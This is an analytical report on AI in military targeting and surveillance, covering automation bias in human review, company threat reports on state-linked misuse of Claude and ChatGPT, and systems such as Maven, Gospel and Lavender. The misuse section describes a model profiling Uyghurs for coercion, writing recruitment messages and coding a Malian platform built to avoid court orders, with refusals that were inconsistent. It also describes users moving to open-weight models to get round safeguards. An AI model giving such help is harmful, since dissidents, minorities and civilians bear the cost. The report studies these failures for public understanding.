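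Algorithm aversion can still kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the crew overruled a combat system that had identified the aircraft correctly. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame these accidents partly on the opposite tendency, an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

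### What an approval proves

A rule that a person must approve each target guarantees a signature, but the person can sign without checking. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. An officer who approves everything without looking will be right 90% of the time, which may seem good. An officer who checks carefully and catches 80 of the errors will approve 920 targets, 20 of them wrong. An auditor can't tell from the signatures which officer let 100 mistakes through, because the signatures don't show which targets were wrong.

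The aircraft experiments avoid this problem because the researchers planted the wrong advice themselves and could count how often people followed it. An army could do the same in training by mixing known false targets into the recommendations. Without a test like this, a high approval rate could mean either that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking its recommendations.

More accurate models may lead people to check them less well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. If a model is wrong once in a hundred targets and an officer reviews 80 an hour, the officer will have about one error to catch every 75 minutes, and it is hard to stay alert for errors that rare.

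The experiments probably make human review look better than it is in the field. Participants committed to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a model's target list sees the model's answer first. Ten rounds are also too few for participants to get bored. And participants only had to reject bad recommendations, while a reviewer in the field also has to notice what the system missed, such as an unmarked clinic next to the target.

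It is harder to tell whether a user has relied too much on a language model than on a system that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile. A two-page summary of a target may be right about the building and wrong about who is in it, and an officer who catches one error in a summary could still accept another. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that conversation and long text answers complicate the older methods of measuring overreliance, and that fluent, persuasive language may make automation bias worse.

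### Designs that help people check

Few methods of getting people to be careful with AI outputs have good evidence behind them. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

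Showing sources seems to help people judge a model's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a language model. When those answers came with sources, people relied less on the wrong ones and more on the right ones. They also relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanation contradicted itself. This is a reason to worry about summaries that hide conflicts between reports, since those conflicts may be the reader's only warning of an error.

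For targeting, the source also has to be independent of whatever led the model to flag the person. If that was phone records, as in the earlier example, a drone image or a second informant would be a better check than the same records.

Written analysis from a language model may not help people judge an AI's advice. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people received advice from an AI while predicting incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding a language model's written analysis of that advice didn't significantly change how accurate people were or how often they followed wrong advice.

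Prompts that force people to think have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested them on people judging an AI's work on writing tasks. People asked to review the AI's assumptions judged its work most accurately. Those given "what if" prompts did worst, though they did only slightly worse than people given no prompt, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. These prompts are only distantly related to appointing someone to argue against a strike, but the results suggest that an army should test such a procedure before relying on it. In targeting, a good assumption to question would be that the record describing the building is still current.

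All three experiments used civilian tasks, where a wrong answer had little consequence for participants. Soldiers who know that people may die might check more carefully, or they might check less because they are tired and under fire.

The evidence on time is indirect. In the aircraft experiment, people deferred more in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Still, reviewers need time to use any of the other designs. (Reports disagree about how long Israeli officers spent on each name from Lavender.) At 80 targets an hour, one officer has 45 seconds for each. If opening the original evidence and looking for a second source took ten minutes per target, keeping up that pace would take 14 officers.

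## Reported attempts to misuse commercial models for surveillance and targeting

The tests and experiments so far used invented cases, volunteers or old public data. Outsiders depend mostly on the companies that run AI models for evidence of what hostile users ask the models to do, because only those companies can read the conversations. The most relevant source is Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026 alongside the company's targeting tests. Anthropic gives each offender a number beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group".

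### The U.S. Navy in the Gulf

In the case labelled GTG-30005, a user linked to Iran collected public data on American naval forces in the region and turned it into recommendations on what to target. Claude helped write a Python program for this, and the user compiled the results into "targeting handbooks". The material included names of American personnel from the captions of public military photographs, transponder codes for ships and aircraft, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of public websites that revealed naval movements. The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in shipboard equipment such as satellite terminals.

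Most of this is reference material. A transponder code identifies a ship only while it is transmitting. Anthropic says the purpose was to identify and track naval positions, but it doesn't report how accurate or recent those positions were. The user had clearly made progress on the "find" step, but nothing published shows that the program could fix a moving warship's position well enough for anyone to hit it.

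Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case. It banned the account, built detections for similar activity and passed what it knew to government authorities. Schuler (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* that Anthropic did not name the user or the ships, bases or areas involved. According to The Siasat Daily's *Iran used Claude to track US warships, plan Khamenei's funeral*, the company also did not say whether Iran used any of the output in a real operation.

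Iran attacked American naval sites in the Gulf this year. Its Revolutionary Guard claimed to have hit the headquarters of the U.S. Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, and the U.S. government says the attack caused damage but no American deaths. It is unclear whether the handbooks were connected to the strikes, because Anthropic doesn't say exactly when the activity took place and a fleet headquarters can be found without a language model.

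Military Times headlined its story *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (Ceder, 2026), but Anthropic had attributed the activity only to an actor with an Iranian "nexus", or connection. A link to the state is plausible, since the account was also developing software for Iranian state systems, including a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers.

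*AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, a July 2026 analysis by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, found no independent confirmation that Iran had used AI on the battlefield. But it cites an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report that the Revolutionary Guard may have benefited from satellite images from MizarVision, a Chinese company that uses AI to identify military sites.

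### Profiles of individual people

A different Iran-linked user, GTG-30004, built an automated tool that used Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The user already had a list of targets, and the tool added what it could find about them in public sources. The published account shows Claude doing research that would otherwise take analysts a long time, but doesn't show it choosing any of the targets.

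Anthropic reports no refusals in this case either. It doesn't say how accurate the profiles were or what happened to the people in them, and it doesn't establish what the profiles were for. The same user was disguising a program that steals passwords, which suggests the profiles were meant for hacking, but a profile that helps someone write a convincing email can also help them physically track the person it describes.

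Anthropic gives much more detail about GTG-14010, an operation aligned with the Chinese government that targeted Uyghurs in Syria, including members of armed units that had recently joined the new Syrian Army. The operators copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels without using Claude. They then used Claude to turn the messages into structured Chinese-language records, match identities across platforms, and locate particular people and Uyghur businesses.

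The operators also used Claude to look for people they could pressure. Claude profiled individuals for money trouble, separation from their families and disillusionment with their cause. The operators singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. That information gives leverage only to someone who can get China's domestic security services to act on it.

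Finally, the operators offered to pay people in Syria to report on the armed units. None of the operators seems to have known Arabic. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised on what to say next. It declined several requests, including ones for covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas.

Anthropic banned the accounts. It believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. It doesn't report that anyone agreed to spy or that anyone's relatives suffered. This is the clearest published case of a commercial model being used both to find people and to act on the result.

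A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghur-related people. The user didn't ask ChatGPT to build the tool, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had built it. Other users asked it who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT found only public information, which didn't identify the funders or the organisers.

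Google has come closer to connecting research done with a model to a later attack. According to The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*, a Chinese hacking group used Google's Gemini model to compile information on specific people in Pakistan, and Google then found "similar targets in Pakistan" in the group's campaign. Even this link is loose, because the targets were not necessarily the same people.

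### A surveillance platform for a whole country

GTG-50027 differs in that Claude wrote software and didn't analyse anybody. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the programming for Lakana 360, a platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks.

Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice traffic. It can recognise a voice across SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register. A language model on the agency's own computers writes a dossier on any phone number that staff enter. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. The consultant designed the platform to get around that rule, and it produces dossiers without requiring a court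 order.

Anthropic reports no refusals in this case. It banned the consultant, but the agency had already deployed the platform, Lakana 360, which is still running. Anthropic notes that the U.S. State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and civil-society members. It doesn't connect any of these abductions to Lakana 360.

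Nobody has published the platform's error rates. If the feature that infers secret meetings wrongly flagged one SIM card in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 25,000 cards, and in that country a flag may lead to an abduction.

### How far to trust company reports

These cases are good evidence that people who work for states or have close ties to them want to use commercial models to find and profile people, and that the models often help. They are much weaker evidence of how common this is, how much difference the models make, and who gets hurt.

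Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. OpenAI called its October 2025 findings a "limited snapshot". Neither company says how many similar requests it found or how many it thinks it missed, so nobody can calculate a rate. The number of Chinese and Iranian cases may reflect who misuses Claude most, where Anthropic's investigators look, or both. A state agency that does similar work under a contract with an AI company would probably not appear in a threat report.

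Outsiders can't read the conversations to check Anthropic's account. Articles in Military Times, Axios and the shipping news site gCaptain mostly repeat that account, so they add little independent evidence.

Anthropic's summary describes a Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts and has shrunk to a single office, where an AI assistant helps produce thousands of investigations a month. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) both repeated this claim. But the case study behind it describes one operator at what was "likely" an intelligence desk, and gives no earlier staff numbers or monthly count of investigations. The claim may still be true, since Anthropic may know more than it published, but readers can't verify it.

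Outside reporting supports some of the findings. In June Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and traced it to the vendor S2T. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described very similar S2T products, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. OpenAI found real activity that matched what a Chinese law enforcement official had written in ChatGPT, using it almost as a diary. Lyngaas (2026), in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT*, reports that the official described faking a dissident's death with an obituary and photos of a gravestone. In 2023 Voice of America had reported false rumours of that dissident's death.

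Anthropic's admissions of failure also deserve more trust than its reports of success, because it has an interest in seeming vigilant and had no obvious reason to invent failures. It said that nearly all the misuse involved older or smaller models. This could mean that the safeguards on its strongest models work, that people had less time to misuse those models, or that Anthropic didn't notice when they did.

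The reports don't contain enough information to measure uplift, which Anthropic defines as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it. Measuring it would require knowing what harm occurred and what the user would have done without AI, and we know neither in the four main cases. Without AI, the Malian consultant might have taken years to build Lakana 360 alone, or might have hired five programmers.

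Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The reported cases fit his account, since their targets are mostly dissidents and minorities that these governments have pursued for decades. His account is less informative about how many people within those groups a government can now watch. In one Iranian case, GTG-34007, a security unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and ended up with 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The same unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those profiles involved Claude.

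### Rules, refusals and bans

Anthropic's usage policy forbids non-consensual surveillance, dossiers on activists and journalists, and weapons development. To enforce it, the company trains Claude to refuse such requests, runs classifiers that scan traffic for forbidden content, and has investigators look for suspicious accounts. It also bars users in some countries, including Iran, though the Iranian cases show that the ban doesn't keep everyone out.

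The refusals were inconsistent:

- In the Uyghur case, Claude declined to help with covert interrogation but helped write the recruitment messages.
- It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but not many of their requests for surveillance software. One result was a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool and harvested people's identities from social networks.
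- In a Chinese case, GTG-14021, it refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest. The user later got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring.
- It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, GTG-30006, but was less reliable with the rest of that user's work.

Refusals seem to depend more on how bad a request sounds than on how much harm it could do. Interrogation sounds cruel, while a database of phone records sounds like routine programming. That would explain why Anthropic reports no refusals in the Mali case, where the software covers more people than in all the other cases combined. Anthropic says it is using these failures to improve its training and safeguards.

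A refusal may also fail to stop the operation. ChatGPT declined to plan a smear campaign against Japan's incoming prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but hashtags attacking her along the lines of the plan still appeared online. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), the user later had ChatGPT edit status reports on the campaign.

Anthropic recently launched classifiers that it says cover high-yield explosives and weapons development. It is unclear whether they would detect someone compiling ship movements, and they seem unlikely to detect someone profiling dissidents. For surveillance, Anthropic relies more on detection methods based on the behaviour of users it has already caught. These methods work best when later users behave similarly.

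Bans take effect late and may not last. One operator described in the report's biology section regained access within days. Sharing information helps somewhat, because several companies can then act against the same people. Anthropic, for example, found a Kenyan propaganda operation after a tip from OpenAI.

### Rescuers, reporters and investigators

A company can't block every request to locate someone or something without also blocking legitimate work. The team that found Air France Flight 447 worked out the wreck's location from fragments of information, much as a targeter does. A journalist who receives a video of an air strike has to work out where it was filmed before publishing it, and Bellingcat uses the same skill to investigate war crimes.

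Misuse and legitimate research can match even in their details. The Iranian user collected the names of American personnel from photo captions, and an investigator might compile a similar list from captions to learn who served in a unit accused of killing prisoners. Another example is a hacking group that used Gemini to research technical jobs and salaries at defence companies. The National CIO Review's *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups* reports Google's comment that such research can resemble ordinary professional inquiry.

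Few people who ask where a photo was taken are hostile, so even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than hostile ones. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 such requests are hostile. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 9 hostile requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones. That could be worthwhile if the 9 would have led to killings, but not if the hostile users could switch to another model while a rescue team lost an hour.

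Companies can do better by looking at what the user wants to know. Rescuers usually look for someone who wants to be found, and journalists more often need the location of an event than someone's home address. Few rescuers or journalists need hundreds of people sorted by ethnicity, politics and whether their relatives can be threatened. A model could therefore help locate a bombed street but refuse to rank people by how easy they are to coerce.

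That rule would have stopped much of the Uyghur operation and perhaps some of the profiling of Israelis. It would have had little effect in Mali, where Claude was shown code rather than information about people. It would also hinder some legitimate work, such as mapping the hundreds of fake accounts in a propaganda network.

Another option is to give fuller access to organisations that prove who they are. This would help a coastguard or a large newspaper, but not a freelance reporter or a family looking for a missing relative. Verifying identity also doesn't establish good purpose, since a genuine state agency such as Mali's intelligence service could pass the check.

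### What a ban can't reach

A ban closes an account on a company's servers, so it doesn't affect someone who runs an open-weight model privately. The developer also can't take back that person's copy or stop them from modifying it.

Several groups in these reports already use open-source or locally run models. According to Infobae, the Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed used ChatGPT and also ran DeepSeek and Qwen models locally. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. A Chinese military researcher, GTG-17002, used Claude to build software that ranked air-defence targets by value and vulnerability, with 12 sites in Taiwan as the default scenario. The researcher connected this software to a model on an internal network. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models once Anthropic's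 safeguards or enforcement caused them too much trouble.

Software that is already deployed is a separate problem that would exist even without open-weight models. Without any language model, Lakana 360 would no longer produce dossiers, but it could presumably still collect call records.

Bans are still worth having. The Malian consultant lost access to the model that did most of the project's programming and will have to fix faults and add features without it. But the best open-weight models score close behind Anthropic's in targeting tests, so a banned user may not lose much by switching to one.

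A developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model, so the best time to test it for this kind of misuse is before publishing it. If the results are worrying, the developer can delay the release or keep the weights private. But a country's rules mostly bind its own developers. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 come from China, so an American ban on open-weight releases wouldn't have kept either of them from Mali's intelligence service.

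Such a ban would also hurt people who have good reasons to run a model themselves. An investigator may not want to send torture victims' testimony to a company's servers, and a reporter in a country Anthropic doesn't serve may have no other choice. Security services would keep the copies they have already downloaded.

Controls on data work regardless of which model the user has. Lakana 360 needs a connection to three phone networks, so mobile operators could limit it more effectively than any AI company by insisting on a court order, if the government let them. The naval handbooks drew on photo captions, which the U.S. Navy could publish without names, but this would also hinder war-crimes investigators who rely on the same captions.

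## Military targeting systems in use

Outsiders learn about armed forces' AI systems from officials' speeches, sellers' demonstrations, court papers, and soldiers who have talked to researchers or reporters. All of these sources provide a lot of information about how fast the systems are, but very little about how often they are wrong.

### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The U.S. Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. Satellites also collect more images than analysts can review. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years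 to review one day of the company's images.

By December 2017 people had labelled 150,000 images to train the first image-recognition models, and analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State had begun using the software. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in combining data from different sources, took over and built the Maven Smart System.

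Officially, "Maven" is the whole programme, including the image-recognition models, and the Maven Smart System is the platform where people see the results. Most people call both "Maven", so it is often unclear whether a published figure describes one model or a staff using the platform.

In 2024 the version of Maven at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. CSIS takes this figure from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and adds that industry sources say the number has since grown significantly. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. He was probably exaggerating, but if he was roughly right, software without any AI would free most of an analyst's day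 just by gathering the data.

*Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, from Tom's Hardware, describes Maven's map, which marks possible targets with yellow boxes and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue boxes. When a user selects a target, a recommendation program proposes aircraft and munitions. The user can compare these by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says this process used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved each detection between them by hand.

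### Where people approve targets

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (March 2026) reports that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets. Palantir says its software doesn't make lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

On the screen, this can be very quick. At a Palantir event in March, Stanley described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click." But a demonstration leaves out most of the staff work. Defense One sets out the fuller process, as described by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

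1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of buildings that forces may not strike.
3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer tells the commander about the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write the orders for the units that will attack.

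Several people could therefore stop a bad strike. Published accounts don't show how long any of them spends on a target or how many proposals they reject.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of them may rarely open it. In 2024 Central Command had about 13,000 Maven accounts, but only about 2,500 people logged in at least a few times a week. If the same share applied now, 100,000 accounts would mean about 19,000 regular users.

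### The 18th Airborne Corps study

The best-known evidence that Maven saves labour comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. One of the corps' generals told a conference that the exercises started as a test of whether software could find a target in wide-area surveillance data and pass it digitally to a unit that would fire (MeriTalk, 2024). In the first exercise, an AI system picked out a tank in satellite images, a person approved the target, and a rocket launcher fired at it. The process took 743 minutes. Later reports give a time of under one minute, though it is unclear whether both times cover the same steps.

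*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, reports that the corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in American military history. It had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps's cell had roughly 20.

Probasco studied how the army and its contractors built the system. Her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon intelligence staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. She didn't run an experiment, and she left out details of how the system works because American forces were using it.

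The comparison doesn't include the number of targets either cell handled or the share they got right, so a reader can't check what "match" means. The corps was also firing at practice targets in an exercise, while the cell in Iraq had to find a wartime enemy hiding among civilians. Twenty years of other progress separate the two, including better access to satellite images and digital forms that replaced manual requests, so AI can't account for the whole difference.

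The figure of 20 also leaves out people who work outside the headquarters. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. In November 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the Pentagon, signed a contract worth up to $708 million over seven years for labelling images to train Maven's models. Some of the work has therefore moved from the headquarters to contractors.

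Still, the saving is probably large. Even if the comparison exaggerated it tenfold, 20 people would be doing the work of 200. But repetition doesn't make the comparison stronger evidence, because the sources that cite it all rely on the same result. CSIS quotes it as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, and Tom's Hardware and many news reports on the Iran war repeat it.

News reports also tend to be unclear about the study's figure of 1,000 good decisions an hour, which includes decisions to reject a target. Army leaders hope that a unit will eventually reach that rate, but nobody has shown that people can do it.

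### How accurate the image recognition is

The accuracy figures cited earlier, 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, are much less favourable to Maven. *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped outside them.

It is unclear whether the 60% is recall or precision. If it is recall, Maven missed four out of ten real objects, and an analyst would have to search the rest of the image for them. If it is precision, four out of ten yellow boxes were wrong, and an analyst would have to reject them. The figures also predate many changes to Maven. During one deployment in Europe, developers revised it 62 times in ten months.

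Soldiers did notice some failures. They told Probasco's team that one algorithm became less accurate as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This is encouraging because it means some users were checking the boxes against the pictures. But these were exercises, where soldiers had developers next to them and time to report problems.

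CSIS says that Maven's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" and that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no newer error rate to support these claims. Its account relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which is a good source on the system's features but a poor one on whether users make worse decisions when they hurry.

### Language models in the Iran campaign

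Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude models to classified networks. Staff could then use a language model inside Maven to ask questions about documents they had uploaded, build assistants that drew on their organisation's data, and create new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from image-recognition models and look for patterns over time. He said they can also help analysts work out what an enemy intends and how to respond.

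On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. Officials and reporters have since published other figures, which count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 a day | Targets Maven could handle with image recognition, up from fewer than 100 before | Manson |
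| 5,000 a day | Targets Maven could handle once it had language models too | Manson |
| 1,000 an hour | Recommendations Maven can generate | Frank Whitworth, who led the NGA until November 2025 |
| About 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck at the start of the war | News reports and CSIS |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets struck with Maven's help | Stanley, in a court statement |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck with Maven's help | Stanley, at a conference |

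The first three figures describe capacity, and the only source for the increase from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day is an anonymous NGA official, who told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster. The wartime figures don't confirm this increase. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is an average of 342 a day, and even the first day only reached the level that Manson attributes to image recognition alone. The number of aircraft and missiles may have limited the pace, so the official could still be right.

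The pace of strikes also fell after the first day. If American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and 2,000 in the first four, they averaged about 333 a day on days two to four, and about 324 a day after that. Staff had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war, when they could spend weeks on it, so the first day's total doesn't show how many targets they could find or check in a day. The later rate is probably a better guide to what the system and its users could sustain, though it too includes targets from the older database.

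Stanley told the conference that the result was "magic on the battlefield". Neither he nor Mazol said how many of the 13,000 targets the staff had identified correctly.

### What Claude did

News reports disagree about Claude's part in choosing these targets. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Washington Post's sources said the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder also cites a Guardian report that the system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

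Defense One describes Claude as an add-on. Citing Joshi, it reports that Claude helps coordinate Maven's other modules and models, a bit like a sophisticated interface for the operator, but doesn't recommend targets directly. A defence official has described a third arrangement, in which people give a model a list of possible targets and the model ranks them.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Post's sources were describing "the system", which includes image-recognition models, databases and intercepts as well as Claude. The coordinates probably come from a sensor or an existing record, because language models are bad at measuring positions to within a few metres. Claude could have collected and ranked those records, and an officer would then have seen a ranked list of targets with coordinates, without knowing which program had supplied which part.

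Defense One supports its view by pointing out that Maven could already combine data and assess strike damage before language models existed, and that Palantir offered other AI models before Claude reached classified networks. This shows that Maven can run without Claude, which the Pentagon has since replaced, but not that Claude's contribution was small. According to the Post, commanders depended on the system so heavily that the administration was ready to use government powers to keep Claude available until it had a replacement.

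If a staff has 3,000 candidate targets and time to examine only 300 properly, whoever ranks them decides which 300 the staff looks at first, even if a human approves every strike. Ranking also can't correct outdated records like those that probably led to the Minab strike.

The legal claim is the least clear. CSIS's account of Palantir's documents includes a policy library that runs on a language model, but the library is meant to help staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies. The public record doesn't establish whether Maven has a similar tool for judging the legality of attacks, or whether the lawyer in Joshi's fourth step uses one.

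### Which model does the work now

The Pentagon stopped using Claude in Maven after a contract dispute with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September 2026 that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. So Maven now uses models from at least two companies, though nobody has said which model handles which task.

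The date Grok came into use is less certain. In June, Stanley said in court that Maven had enabled American forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) places this in the first four days of the war and quotes him as saying it showed the efficiency that the government version of Grok had made possible. But CSIS wrote that same month that Anthropic had powered Maven's language-model functions "to date". Michael has also said that the Pentagon relied on a single AI vendor and couldn't easily switch on others, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

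Stanley's statement was sworn, which should give it some weight. But the government was asking the court to dismiss a lawsuit against a Mississippi power plant that supplies the data centres behind Grok, so it had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. In the passages quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, Stanley credits Maven with enabling the strikes and Grok with making operations more efficient, but he doesn't describe Grok's role in any particular strike. Claude probably did most of the language-model work in those four days, and Grok may have had a smaller part.

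Stanley also said that the government's Grok model processes nearly two billion tokens a day, or as many as six million pages of text. He listed recruitment and readiness among its uses as well as targeting, so the total does not show how much of that text concerns targets.

The change of model makes the evidence about Claude less useful for judging Maven today. A new model may rank the same list differently, miss different contradictions and refuse different requests. Michael publicly argued for the new models by saying that users prefer them and that one is faster. Users can judge speed and convenience well, but they would struggle to notice a slightly higher error rate. If the Pentagon compared the models' errors before switching, it hasn't published the results.

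Most of what an outsider would need is classified or at least unpublished:

- how many targets a language model proposed, as opposed to sorting or summarising targets that people had already listed
- how many proposals staff rejected, and why
- how long each approval took
- how often the targets turned out to be something else
- whether staff can see which parts of a target's file a language model wrote

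Language models may soon matter more in Maven. In September 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence written with language models. It is unclear whether Maven now does this.

### Israel's Gospel

Israel's military has used at least two AI systems to generate targets in Gaza. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender lists people. Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, developed Gospel, and the military's targets directorate uses it. The military set up the directorate in 2019 because the air force kept running out of targets.

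Gospel searches surveillance data for things that resemble known enemy sites, such as rocket launchers, command posts and the homes of suspected fighters. It passes its recommendations to an analyst, who decides whether to send them on. The military hasn't published a list of the data Gospel uses, but outside experts think it combines very large amounts from many sources.

Aviv Kohavi, who commanded the Israeli military until 2023, said that Gospel produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war and that forces attacked half of them. Before that, he said, analysts had found about 50 targets a year in Gaza. But according to NPR, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war came from Gospel. The war lasted about eleven days, so Kohavi's rate would have given about 1,100 targets and 550 attacks. He may have meant the best days, or the output of the whole directorate, but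 either way his figure is not a reliable measure of Gospel's output.

The numbers for the war that began in October 2023 are larger, but Gospel's share of them is even harder to determine. By early November the directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets, and by mid-December Israel said it had struck more than 22,000. NPR could not establish how many of these came from Gospel.

A study of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group sympathetic to the Israeli military, found that Gospel had plenty of examples of targets to learn from but lacked examples of things that only looked like targets. Analysts had thrown away the intelligence on sites they examined and decided were not targets. A model trained this way is likely to flag too many sites, because it has never learned to distinguish a rocket workshop from an ordinary one. The institute's vice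 president said he hoped the military had since fixed this.

Other software handles later steps of the kill chain. Fire Factory calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. Bloomberg reported before the war that the program cut this work from hours to minutes. A senior military source told The Guardian that another algorithm estimates how many civilians remain in a building and displays the result as green, yellow or red. The colours are quick to read but don't show the estimated number or its uncertainty.

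### Lavender

Most public information about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Those outlets shared the testimony with The Guardian, so the three count as one source for these claims, though testimony from six officers is much stronger evidence than testimony from one.

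According to the officers, Lavender processed data on people in Gaza to identify possible junior members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point it listed as many as 37,000 men. Their published accounts don't explain in detail what went into the system or how it selected people. They say the military checked a sample of the names, found 90% of them correct, and then approved sweeping use of the list.

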